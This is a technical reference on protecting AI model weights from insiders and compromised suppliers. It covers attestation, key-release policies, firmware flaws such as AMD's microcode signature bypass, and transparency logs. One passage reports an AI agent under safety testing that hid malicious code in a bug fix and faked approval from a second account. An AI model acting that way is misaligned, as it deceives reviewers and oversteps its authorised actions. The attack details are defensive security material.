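A server may contain several small computers, each with its own firmware. For example, one chip can measure the network card's software while another measures the main processor's. Checking only the main processor would miss an altered network card. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a signed policy for each server that covers all these chips.

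| Part of the policy | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Root certificate for each measuring chip | Checking that its signatures are genuine |
| Unique identity of each chip | Detecting a substituted chip |
| Expected version of each chip's own firmware | Detecting outdated firmware |
| Expected measurement of each boot stage | Detecting the wrong software |
| Name and position of each chip | Helping repair systems find it |
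| Revocation serial number | Cancelling the policy when the intended software changes |

Before Google's scheduler sends work to a server, it sends a random number to each measuring chip. The chip signs this number together with its measurements, so an insider can't replay an earlier valid response. The scheduler then compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, the server receives user data and short-lived credentials for the job.

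Google keeps each policy on the server it describes, so that the scheduler doesn't depend on a central database. The signature stops an administrator from editing the policy, but not from putting back an older signed one. Each policy therefore has a serial number, which Google adds to a revocation list when the server's intended software changes. Each verifier checks its own copy of the list. New lists go out in the background, so a verifier may accept a revoked policy for a while. Google can send a list urgently, and a lab should measure how long that takes.

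If a server fails the check, an automated system tries to reinstall its software. Google says most failures come from faulty releases, and a rollout stops automatically if it causes a growing number of failures. This is sensible for a huge fleet, but an insider's failed attempt could be mistaken for an ordinary fault, and reinstalling the software could destroy the evidence. A lab with far fewer servers can save the measurements and the disk before reinstalling, and have its security team explain every failure on a server that handles weights.

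### Releasing the weight-decryption key to a TEE

A lab could seal the weight-decryption key to each server, as Google does with machine credentials. A central key-release service is easier to audit because it applies one policy to every server and records every release in one log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the service gives the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running an approved image.

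The design commonly uses two keys. The lab encrypts its 2-terabyte weight file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside the key-release service. It can store the encrypted data key next to the file. When a server needs the weights:

1. The host loads the image into a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
2. The program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key.
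3. It opens a secure connection to the key-release service. It sends the encrypted data key and an attestation document, in which the hardware has signed the measurements and the temporary public key.
4. The service verifies the document and compares the measurements with its release policy.
5. If they match, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
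6. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Programs on the host carry these messages, but they can't read the data key because they don't have the temporary private key. Chen can't substitute another public key because the hardware's signature covers the original one. If Chen loads a home-made image into the TEE, its measurements won't match those of the approved image.

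The release policy also has to reject TEEs in debug mode, since an administrator can inspect a program running in that mode. And the service has to check the hardware's signature correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could exploit a mistake in that check to get a malicious image accepted.

The AI accelerator also needs protection, because it does most of the calculations. Some accelerators have their own TEE and can attest to their state. Others are attached to the main processor's TEE, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight" because the weights cross the connection unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which a protected virtual machine receives the key after attestation and uses a protected accelerator through an attested channel. Every component that can read unencrypted weights must be inside the attested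 area, so the lab can't leave its fast-changing serving software out of the measurements.

### Three places for the key-release service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where a lab could run the service.

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the lab's account | Easy to set up, and may already support attestation | The account's administrators can change the policy, and the provider could bypass it |
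| The lab's own service, on a machine it controls | Neither the cloud provider nor the cloud account's administrators control it | The lab has to build secure key storage and attestation checks, and protect a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require the third option because they call for keeping weight-encryption keys isolated in a TEE. If a TEE has no permanent storage, the lab may have to keep one running constantly to hold the key in its encrypted memory.

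The second option prevents an attacker from editing the policy through the cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but the lab's own administrators still run the machine, and somebody has to update its policy whenever a new image is ready. An insider at the lab may therefore still be able to edit the policy by using a different person's account.

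The third option can give more protection if the lab writes the release rules into the TEE's image. The lab then can't change the rules without releasing a new image, which requires two reviewers, matching builds and a signature. The old image also needs a rule for passing the key to its successor. A rule that is too broad, such as "any image with our signature", would also give the key to old and experimental images.

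For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to load weights. An insider who had secretly changed the policy would then have to wait for a planned connection, when colleagues are more likely to be watching. This works better for a model that runs unchanged for weeks than for one whose servers restart every hour.

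### Why a policy editor is as powerful as a signer

A dishonest signer can make the lab's servers accept a harmful image, but someone who edits the key-release policy dishonestly can have the key sent to an unsigned image on a machine the lab doesn't own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that whoever may edit the policy "can technically decrypt the model architecture & weights". In their example, an attacker takes over an administrator's AWS account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and gains access with "a simple policy edit".

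NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator and a malicious image from the model's owner among the threats its design doesn't protect against. NVIDIA does separate the roles by default, so the people in charge of key release don't also administer hosts and virtual machines. That prevents one person from both approving an image and loading it, but an editor with a copy of the encrypted weights and a suitable machine elsewhere doesn't need the lab's hosts.

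Several people who are not editors have the same power, including anyone who can grant editing rights, change the code that verifies attestation documents, or replace the list of manufacturers' certificates that the service accepts.

The lab should therefore keep the policy in its protected branch and have the service accept only versions that two people have approved. It could also let the signing service add each image's measurements to the policy automatically after its usual checks. Editors would then rarely need to change the policy by hand, and any manual edit would stand out. Under the draft SL5 standard's two-person rule for protected models, at least one of the two approvers must come from the most strictly vetted staff group. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing two-person approval by splitting a secret between the approvers, so that neither can act alone even with full control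 of their own account.

### Retired images with valid signatures

Suppose the lab signs version 41 of its serving image in March. In May, engineers find that a malformed request lets an attacker run code inside it, and they release version 42. The signature on version 41 is still valid, and its measurements have not changed. If the key-release policy still lists those measurements, Chen can load version 41, receive the key and use the flaw to copy the weights, without an accomplice or any tampering with the build pipeline.

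Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a TEE). The problem gets worse over time because every fixed flaw leaves behind another signed image that still contains it, and the fix may show an insider where the flaw is.

| Defence | Effect on version 41 | What the lab has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its measurements from the release policy | It gets no key | Every copy of the policy needs the change, including backups |
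| Set a minimum version of 42 | Neither it nor anything older gets a key | Nobody may lower the minimum alone, and the signature must cover the version number |
| Revoke its credentials and policies | A server that runs it can't join the network | The revocation has to reach every verifier |
| Bind new secrets to version 42 | It can't decrypt them | The old secrets must stop working |

Requiring a minimum version is the safest default because nobody has to remember to block each bad image. But it conflicts with automatic rollback, which needs the previous version to remain usable. The lab can accept the current version and the one before it, and raise the minimum immediately if the older one has a security flaw. If the current version then fails, engineers have to fix it quickly or take the service down. For servers that hold weights, that risk is usually better than leaving the flawed version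 usable.

Changing the policy doesn't affect a server that already has the key. A server that started version 41 in April still has decrypted weights in memory, so the lab also has to restart it with version 42. If somebody has already extracted the data key, no policy change will help, because they can decrypt any copy of the file they downloaded earlier. Many employees in the invented lab can download the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the theft of encrypted weights as a security problem because a thief can keep them until a key leaks or the encryption fails.

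Live updates, such as those AWS makes to its hypervisor, create a similar gap, because a measurement taken at start-up doesn't cover code loaded later. A lab should either restart its servers for every kernel change or have the running kernel check each update as strictly as the key-release service would.

### The SL5 draft's rules for code near the weights

Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules to Weight Enclaves, their term for isolated areas for systems that need direct access to a protected model, whether to train it, run it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. Only software on an approved list may run there, and all code must first pass testing and be signed. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and types another.

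These rules would slow research, so the draft lets AI models write and run experiments without full human review in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. Google found that reviewing every change didn't suit experimental machine-learning code, and the draft handles this by keeping such code away from the weights. In the invented lab, the 40 engineers who might run unreviewed code under the *research* identity would lose direct access to the best model. Most of the burden would fall on researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need the weights and often don't know what they will want to measure next.

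To run a model, a server sends its accelerators a long series of small programs, such as one that multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) and one that copies results. The draft extends the signing rule to these programs by requiring the accelerator to verify a signature on each one, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.

Signatures don't solve the whole problem, because an attacker can combine permitted operations to leak data. Suppose part of a model is the matrix

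W = (0.7 0.2; 0.1 0.9),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the input (1, 0) by W gives (0.7, 0.2), which is the first row of the weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second row. Multiplication is a normal step in running a model, and so is copying a result to the server's main memory. An insider who controls the order of the steps and their inputs could use two approved programs to read out the matrix row by row.

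Thiergart and colleagues write that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this, and describe two possible solutions. The accelerator's firmware could require operations to run in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or engineers could merge many steps into a few larger programs and verify that these programs don't leak data, alone or in combination. (Engineers call such a program a fused kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) The second approach doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complex.

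Both approaches suit routine serving best, because it repeats the same steps for every request. Researchers who study a model's internal workings deliberately read intermediate results, which makes it hard to say which sequences are safe. The draft lists the feasibility of both approaches as an open question for all four uses of the weights. Until somebody answers it, a limit on how much data can leave the area has to serve as a backstop.

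Available hardware has other shortcomings. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas under the draft, the accelerator should control both itself. They recommend that labs test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they reject unsigned code and produce valid attestations.

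### What AI companies have published

Anthropic has published more than most AI companies about how it protects weights. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, mentions more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and a rule that staff devices run only approved software. Anthropic described both controls again in a risk report in early 2026. The software rule protects employees' computers from malware, which is different from restricting what a server with weights may run.

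The same risk report states that these protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Defending against them would require investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic's definition probably fits most of the people this reference is about, including the invented lab's deployment administrators.

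Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes stronger measures the company considered in February 2026. One candidate project was a study of whether it could use TEEs and similar protection throughout model development. Another was a trial in which all staff, including researchers, would use models through a fixed interface and never handle raw weights. Either would have reduced what a single insider could reach. By April, Anthropic had instead chosen to prototype its work under extreme security and to develop a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This verification helps detect altered weights but doesn't prevent anyone from copying them.

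In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", and it had listed the controls it would need for extreme security and begun putting them into production. On the same day it added a goal for platform security, because it is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers. This means taking over work that a cloud provider such as AWS would otherwise do, including the checks on firmware and start-up.

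Cohere, another AI developer, has published a more complete design for a different purpose. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in TEEs so that nobody else can read a customer's prompts and answers. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties the customer doesn't have to trust. The components the customer must trust include the chips, the attestation service and "the reproducible build pipeline" that produces the image and registers its measurements. An insider would therefore target that pipeline, though Cohere says outsiders can audit it because it is open source.

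A customer's software checks the attestation result before it sends any data. According to Cohere, an Intel service examines the evidence on servers with Intel's technology, while a program on the customer's side does so on AMD servers. A lab that wants to protect weights this way must also choose who runs the verifier. Whoever runs it could approve a false result, so the lab should either run it under a two-person rule or require two independent verifiers to agree.

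### The lab's 13 remaining employees

The invented lab now makes four changes:

- The key-release service accepts only attestation documents signed by hardware, which cover the firmware, the kernel and the serving software.
- Two of the five editors must approve every change to the release policy, to the service itself or to the list of people who can edit either.
- The policy has a minimum version, and the lab raises it as soon as it has replaced a flawed image.
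- Servers that hold weights restart for every kernel update.

| Route | Could act alone before | Could act alone now | Colluders needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Signing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Deployment and boot policy | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Key release | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Suppliers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, so counted as 1 |
| **Whole lab** | **13, plus suppliers' staff** | **Suppliers' staff** | **1** |

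Chen can still load a home-made kernel, but it won't receive the key unless two editors add it to the policy, so that route takes three people. Two dishonest editors don't need Chen, because they can send the key to a machine of their own. The five editors make 10 possible pairs. If each employee again has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of turning against the lab, the yearly risk falls from about 1.3% (at least one of the 13 turning) to about 0.001% (at least two of the five editors turning).

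If the lab forgets to raise the minimum version after fixing a serious flaw, the new zero in the deployment row no longer holds, because each of the eight deployment administrators can load the old image and act alone again.

An attacker could still compromise the whole lab with only one colluder, if that person works at a supplier. The attestation document lists the firmware that a server and its accelerators booted, and the lab compares this with the version its supplier released. If someone at the supplier has put harmful code into the official version, the measurements will still match.

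## Firmware and drivers signed by suppliers

The supplier row in the hypothetical lab's table still contains a 1 because every server also runs code that suppliers compile and sign before delivering it. The lab usually can't read the source of this code or rebuild it.

### Which supplier code can reach the weights

| Code | What it does | Who normally signs it | Can it reach decrypted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
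| Processor microcode | Tells the processor how to carry out its more complex instructions | Intel or AMD | Yes, because it controls the processor beneath the kernel |
| Boot firmware | Starts the hardware and loads the kernel | The server maker, unless the lab has its own key in the hardware | Yes, by altering the kernel or staying active afterwards |
| Management-controller firmware | Runs a small separate computer that administrators use to restart and update the server | The server maker | Usually, by changing the boot firmware or the host's operating system |
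| Network-card firmware | Moves data between the network and the server's memory | The card maker | Yes, unless other hardware limits which memory the card can read |
| Accelerator firmware | Manages the chip that does most of the calculations | The accelerator maker | Yes, because the chip's own memory holds the weights |
| Closed drivers and libraries | Let the kernel and the serving software use the accelerator | The accelerator maker | Yes, because they handle the weights as part of their normal work |

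Microcode is the hardest of these to examine. Manufacturers keep its details confidential, which prevents independent audits, as *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023) points out. *EntrySign*, a 2025 talk by Google security researchers, says microcode has maximum control over the processor core. A TEE doesn't protect against malicious microcode, because the processor itself enforces the TEE.

Network cards and fast storage drives can read and write memory without going through the processor. A component called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory they can reach, but the firmware has to turn it on. Secure Blink, a security news site, reports that some motherboards' firmware showed this protection as active early in start-up when it wasn't. The weights aren't in memory at that stage, but a malicious card could alter the kernel before it starts. A TEE that encrypts its memory gives better protection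 here because the card would read only encrypted data.

### Why the lab's rules don't bind a supplier's staff

The invented lab requires two people to approve every change in its own repository. An engineer at a network-card company works in a different repository, under whatever rules that company has chosen, and the company signs the result with its own key. Companies further down the chain can't see much either. In its entry on *CVE-2024-56161*, Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, writes that it has "very limited to no visibility and control over binary blobs" from outside vendors. (A binary blob is a compiled file without source code.)

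An insider at a supplier could put harmful code into an official release. The lab's staff would install it in good faith, so the insider would need no accomplice at the lab. But the same release goes to many other customers, any of whom might discover the code. An insider who can call the supplier's signing service could avoid this by signing a special version for one customer and sending it as an urgent fix.

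Someone who steals the supplier's key, as happened to MSI, can also sign a special version, but still has to get it onto a server. A lab employee with permission to update firmware could do that. Sometimes the signature check is faulty, so an attacker doesn't need the key.

### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

AMD processors are supposed to accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. In February 2025, Google disclosed that its researchers could write their own updates and make the processors accept them without AMD's private key. The flaw affects Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

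A signature covers a file's hash, so the scheme fails if an attacker can find a second file with the same hash. AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, which was designed for a different purpose. CMAC combines a file with a secret key to produce a short tag, and anyone who knows the key can construct other files with the same tag.

In a toy version, the tag starts at 0, and for each number in the file, you add the number, multiply by the key and keep the last digit. With a key of 3, the file (4, 5) gives 2 and then 1, so its tag is 1. Suppose an attacker who knows the key wants the file to start with 6, which gives 8 after the first step. They can work out that a second number of 9 brings the tag back to 1. The files (4, 5) and (6, 9) have the same tag, so a signature on one is valid for the other.

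Every processor must contain the CMAC key to check microcode updates, so an attacker needs to extract it from only one chip. Google found that AMD's key was already public, because AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication and kept using it until at least Zen 4. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation.

An attacker needs administrator privileges on the server to exploit the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*. The flaw matters mainly because it undermines AMD's TEE, which should keep even administrators out. On an unpatched AMD server in the invented lab, Chen's home-made kernel still couldn't get the key, but Chen could use it, without an accomplice, to load altered microcode and might then be able to read the memory of a genuine TEE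 on the same machine. TechSpot reported that the altered microcode lasts only until the next restart. That can still be long enough to copy the weights.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates a separate security processor, so the new check is in place before the main processor can load a tampered update. Operating-system updates alone can't fully fix the flaw, so customers also need new boot firmware from their server maker. Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, seven weeks before the public announcement. In January, the computer maker ASUS revealed the fix early by mentioning it on a download page.

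Although a lab can't inspect the new microcode, it can require servers to run it. AMD's attestation reports include the microcode version, so the key-release service can withhold keys from any server still running an older version.

### The Supermicro management controllers

Supermicro's management controllers also check a signature before they install new firmware. In several products, however, the update file itself contained the table listing which parts to check. Researchers at Binarly could use this to make the controller check genuine signed parts while it installed something else.

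Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that an attacker who gets malicious firmware past the validation check gains complete control of the server's baseboard management controller and access to its main operating system, and that the firmware survives a restart of the controller. Binarly describes an attacker who tricks an administrator into installing the firmware, but an insider who is the administrator can install it directly.

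Supermicro published its first fix in January 2025. In September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported a way around it and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both flaws, and Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026.

In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined the new firmware for two server boards and concluded that it blocks this kind of attack. But Supermicro still uses the same signing key, so its signatures on the flawed versions remain valid, and only other checks stop someone from reinstalling those versions. On one board, the new check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, whereas the old one ran in a protected area. Someone who already has full control of that operating system might be able to bypass the new check.

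In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed over a dozen flaws in management controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others, as reported in TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found about 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Even correctly signed controller firmware may have such flaws, so a lab should put its controllers on a separate network and limit who can update them.

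### An 18-year-old flaw in boot firmware

The most serious successor in 2026 was a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build boot firmware. The flaw dates from 2008 and is in the code that lets a server load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker who can reach the server during a network boot can run code before the operating system loads. Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled.

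The attacker has to know which firmware build the server runs, and an insider can find that out more easily than an outsider. The flaw may also weaken measured boot. On many servers the boot firmware measures the kernel, so an attacker who controls that firmware could record the approved kernel's hash and start a different kernel. A TEE that relies on a separate processor for its measurements would still protect the key.

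The discoverers had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027. But in September the firmware supplier AMI published a fix that described the flaw, and a public advisory followed in October, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). Attackers could then study the fix while manufacturers were still preparing updates for each server model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. In the meantime, a lab can turn off network booting, or allow it only on a network that very few people can reach.

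### What a lab can do about supplier code

The table lists a lab's main options, from weakest to strongest. They work best in combination.

| Option | Main cost | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve exact hashes | Staff time for every release, and slower security fixes | Now, for any code that the server measures or checks at start-up |
| Require the lab's own signature | Another key to protect | Now for Linux drivers, but for firmware only if the hardware supports it |
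| Obtain the source and an outside audit | Specialist reviewers for each product, usually paid by the supplier | Only for products whose suppliers agree |
| Replace firmware with open code | Engineers to adapt and maintain it for each server model | In production at Google, but not for microcode or the earliest boot code |
| Buy hardware with an open root of trust | Less choice of hardware, and early negotiations with suppliers | OpenTitan chips are in production; Caliptra depends on each chip maker |

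**Exact hashes.** A server that trusts a supplier's certificate will run everything the supplier has signed with it, including forgotten tools. In June 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* listed 12 programs, signed by makers including Acer, ASUS and AMD, that an administrator could use to bypass Secure Boot. Most were command-line tools for diagnosing a computer before its operating system starts. The fix was to add them to each machine's list of forbidden software. A lab that had approved only the hashes of the programs it needed would already have been safe.

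This also stops a special version signed with a stolen key, as long as the lab gets the expected hash from a separate source, such as another customer. It doesn't stop harmful code in the official release, because the lab will approve that release.

**The lab's own signature.** The lab can enforce its choice by making the server reject code that the lab hasn't signed. *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) describes how Google's cloud customers can do this for accelerator drivers. The customer creates a certificate, signs the driver and adds the certificate to the machine's trusted list. A script does this in up to 30 minutes, but Secure Boot is off by default, so customers have to turn it on. They should also check which other certificates the machine trusts, since code signed under any of those will still run.

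If the invented lab's signing service requires two approvals for supplier code, an insider at the supplier would need two accomplices at the lab to get a special version signed, making three colluders. If the insider tampers with the official release instead, the number is still one, because honest staff at the lab would sign it.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. A supplier gives its source code to an approved security company, which reviews it and publishes a short signed report. The report lists the firmware's hash and any serious problems that remain. The supplier can keep its source confidential, and a lab can check that the hash matches the firmware on its servers.

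An audit is the first of these options that could find harmful code in an official release, but reviewers miss carefully disguised flaws, and each report covers only one version. A lab should ask whether the reviewers built the firmware from the source themselves. If they didn't, a build administrator at the supplier could have changed the firmware after the review.

Access to source code also doesn't mean anyone has examined it. EDK II was public throughout the 18 years, but the part with the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Google and Anthropic eventually used AI to find the flaw, and Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone. A lab that obtains a supplier's source can now run similar reviews on every release, at much lower cost than a human audit.

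**Open firmware.** If firmware is open source, the lab can apply its own two-party review, provenance checks and independent builds. LinuxBoot, an open-source project that Google uses in production, replaces much of a server's boot firmware with a Linux kernel and a small set of tools. The replaced parts include the supplier's network drivers, so LinuxBoot can remove the component that contained the EDK II flaw.

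The lab can't replace the first two stages of start-up, which are specific to the chips on each board and take up about 10% of the firmware's storage. Some supplier drivers also have to stay because they contain proprietary settings, such as those for memory timing. The lab also has to buy servers that accept its own signing key.

OpenBMC, which several large data-centre operators use, is the main open alternative for management controllers. It has serious flaws too. In *Lights Out*, todb (2026) announced that runZero had found ways to bypass OpenBMC's login and gain extra privileges. But a lab using OpenBMC can fix such a flaw on the day it learns of it, without waiting for a supplier.

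All these measures depend on the root of trust, the component that checks the first code to run. OpenTitan is an open design for a separate security chip. Google and its partners launched it in 2019, and the chip maker Nuvoton began producing it in 2025. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started in 2022, is an open design that chip makers build into their own processors and accelerators. It measures a chip's firmware and signs attestations. It can also require the owner's signature on Caliptra's own firmware in addition to the manufacturer's.

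A lab can't add Caliptra to a chip it has already bought, so it has to ask for Caliptra when negotiating with suppliers. An open design also doesn't prove that a factory built the chip correctly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. They recommend inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These methods might reveal a swapped component, but they are much less likely to find a small change inside a modern processor.

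### Should accelerators accept only the manufacturer's firmware?

The SL5 draft requires accelerators that handle protected models to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the server that hosts them. Thiergart and colleagues explain that the firmware implements all the accelerator's other protections. Anyone who can change it can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption of data going in and out.

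Requiring suppliers to sign firmware would stop Chen from installing home-made accelerator firmware, but the manufacturer's own staff could still change it, as could any government that can compel the manufacturer to do so. The requirement would also prevent a lab from replacing the firmware with open code that it has reviewed itself.

To depend less on any one supplier, the draft requires two network encryption devices in series, from different companies, so that an attacker has to defeat both. This doesn't work for accelerators, because each one needs the decrypted weights to compute. Buying from a second company would give staff at both companies a possible route to the weights.

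A better solution is to require two signatures on the same firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the lab. The draft's wording doesn't rule this out. Chen couldn't install anything the manufacturer hadn't signed, and the manufacturer couldn't update the lab's accelerators without the lab's approval. The lab would still be approving code it probably can't read, so it should also ask for an outside audit.

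The lab can contractually require each supplier to show an independent auditor that it enforces two-party review, compares independent builds and lets nobody use its signing key alone. The lab could then assume that an attack through that supplier would take two people working together instead of one. But if the server contains parts from five suppliers and only four can show this, one person at the fifth is still enough for an attack, so the lab should replace or remove that supplier's part.

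## Public logs, staged rollouts and limits on outbound data

Even if every supplier passed an audit, Ana and Ben could steal the invented lab's weights by getting a harmful change approved. Ana could also do it alone if she deceived an honest reviewer. The resulting image would pass all the lab's later checks.

An AI agent attempted something similar in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models without their normal safeguards and with internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes how the agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake an approval.

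In case a harmful image passes every check, a lab can make sure the image leaves a trace that nobody can erase, and can slow the theft of weights so that someone has time to find the trace.

### A record that nobody can quietly change

An administrator can delete entries from an ordinary log, and a configuration mistake can stop it from recording at all. For 11 months, according to ai.rud.is, a setting at Anthropic turned off the filters that block dangerous biology requests for about 50,000 people who rate the company's models through outside vendors. The same setting turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so none of that traffic reached a reviewer.

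A transparency log is an append-only record that lets anyone who checks it detect a removed or altered entry. The lab adds an entry for every image it signs, and the key-release service refuses any image without one. If logging stops, the service refuses all new images, so somebody notices the failure.

The log combines its entries in a hash tree. Suppose it holds eight releases and uses a toy hash function that combines two numbers by tripling the left one, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. The top row below shows the hash of each release, and each later row combines neighbouring pairs from the row above.

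| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Releases 1 to 8 | 14, 25, 31, 27, 52, 18, 40, 68 |
| Pairs | 67, 20, 74, 88 |
| Groups of four | 21, 10 |
| Root | 73 |

For example, releases 5 and 6 give 3 × 52 + 18 = 174, which becomes 74. The lab signs the root, 73, and publishes it to everyone who relies on the log.

**Proof that an entry is included.** To show that release 6 is in the log, the log server supplies three numbers: 52, 88 and 21. The key-release service already knows the release's own hash, 18, and calculates:

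1. 3 × 52 + 18 = 174, which gives 74.
2. 3 × 74 + 88 = 310, which gives 10.
3. 3 × 21 + 10 = 73, which matches the signed root.

Each number added to the proof doubles the size of the log it can cover, so a log with a million entries needs a proof of only about 20 numbers.

**Proof that nothing was removed.** Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was 37, the last two digits of 3 × 21 + 74 = 137. To show that the log has only grown since then, the server supplies 21, 74 and 88. The auditor uses 21 and 74 to recalculate the old root, then uses all three numbers to calculate the new one. The last two digits of 3 × 74 + 88 = 310 are 10, and 3 × 21 + 10 gives the new root, 73. Both roots therefore cover the same first six releases.

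If an insider later replaces the hash of release 6 with 19, the root becomes 76, and no set of numbers should lead to both 37 and 76. (In the toy version, somebody could find such a set by trial and error. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how.)

The log's operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing the key-release service one that includes the harmful release and the auditors one that omits it. Each version would pass both kinds of check. Independent witnesses make this difficult. A witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. The key-release service and the auditors accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

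If *k* of *n* witnesses must sign each version of the log, two conflicting versions need 2*k* signatures. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses must have signed both. The operator therefore needs one dishonest witness if two of three must sign, and three if four of five must sign.

Sigstore runs a public log of this kind, called Rekor, for open-source software. Each entry records a file's hash, its signature and a certificate or key that identifies the signer. Developers can monitor the log for signatures under their own names that they didn't make, but misuse goes unnoticed if nobody checks. An entry also doesn't show whether the file is safe. For example, the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, which npm records in Sigstore's log.

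### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to answer AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. These requests may contain private information, so PCC has to protect users' data even from Apple's staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any interface that would let staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a serious outage. It also rules out loading additional software onto a running server to widen staff access.

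Apple's staff could still release a new software image that copies users' data. To address this, Apple promised to publish the image of every production build and to make users' devices refuse any server that doesn't run a listed one. The software developer Willison, in *11th June 2024* (2024), considered this the most impressive part of the design.

The published images include the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables, according to Apple's announcement as reproduced on the German technology site ComputerBase. Apple puts the measurements of all code that runs on PCC into a transparency log. A device then checks a server as follows:

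1. The server starts, and its hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements of its software and a public key.
2. The device checks the signature and looks for the measurements among the releases in the log.
3. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
4. If it doesn't, it sends that server nothing it can decrypt.

An Apple employee who wanted to run a data-stealing software image would have to list it where outsiders could examine it. Apple's design also aims to stop attackers from targeting particular users, so that they would have to attack many people at once, which is easier to notice.

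Outside researchers can test Apple's Private Cloud Compute software as well as read its log. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes Mac tools that check the log's consistency, start a release in a virtual machine, and let researchers modify and debug it. Apple also released the source code of selected components, including code that a user's device uses to check servers, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, the virtual machine version has "minor modifications", so researchers who use it are not testing exactly what the servers run, though they can examine the production images as files.

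In 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA accelerators and Google's Titan chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that users' devices will still trust only software Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish all binaries and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

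Two of the additions would also suit a lab that worries about its suppliers. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, which makes a swapped machine easier to detect. It also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors to attest to the software on any component that could leak users' data if compromised. This would make it harder for one dishonest employee at one chip maker to fake an attestation.

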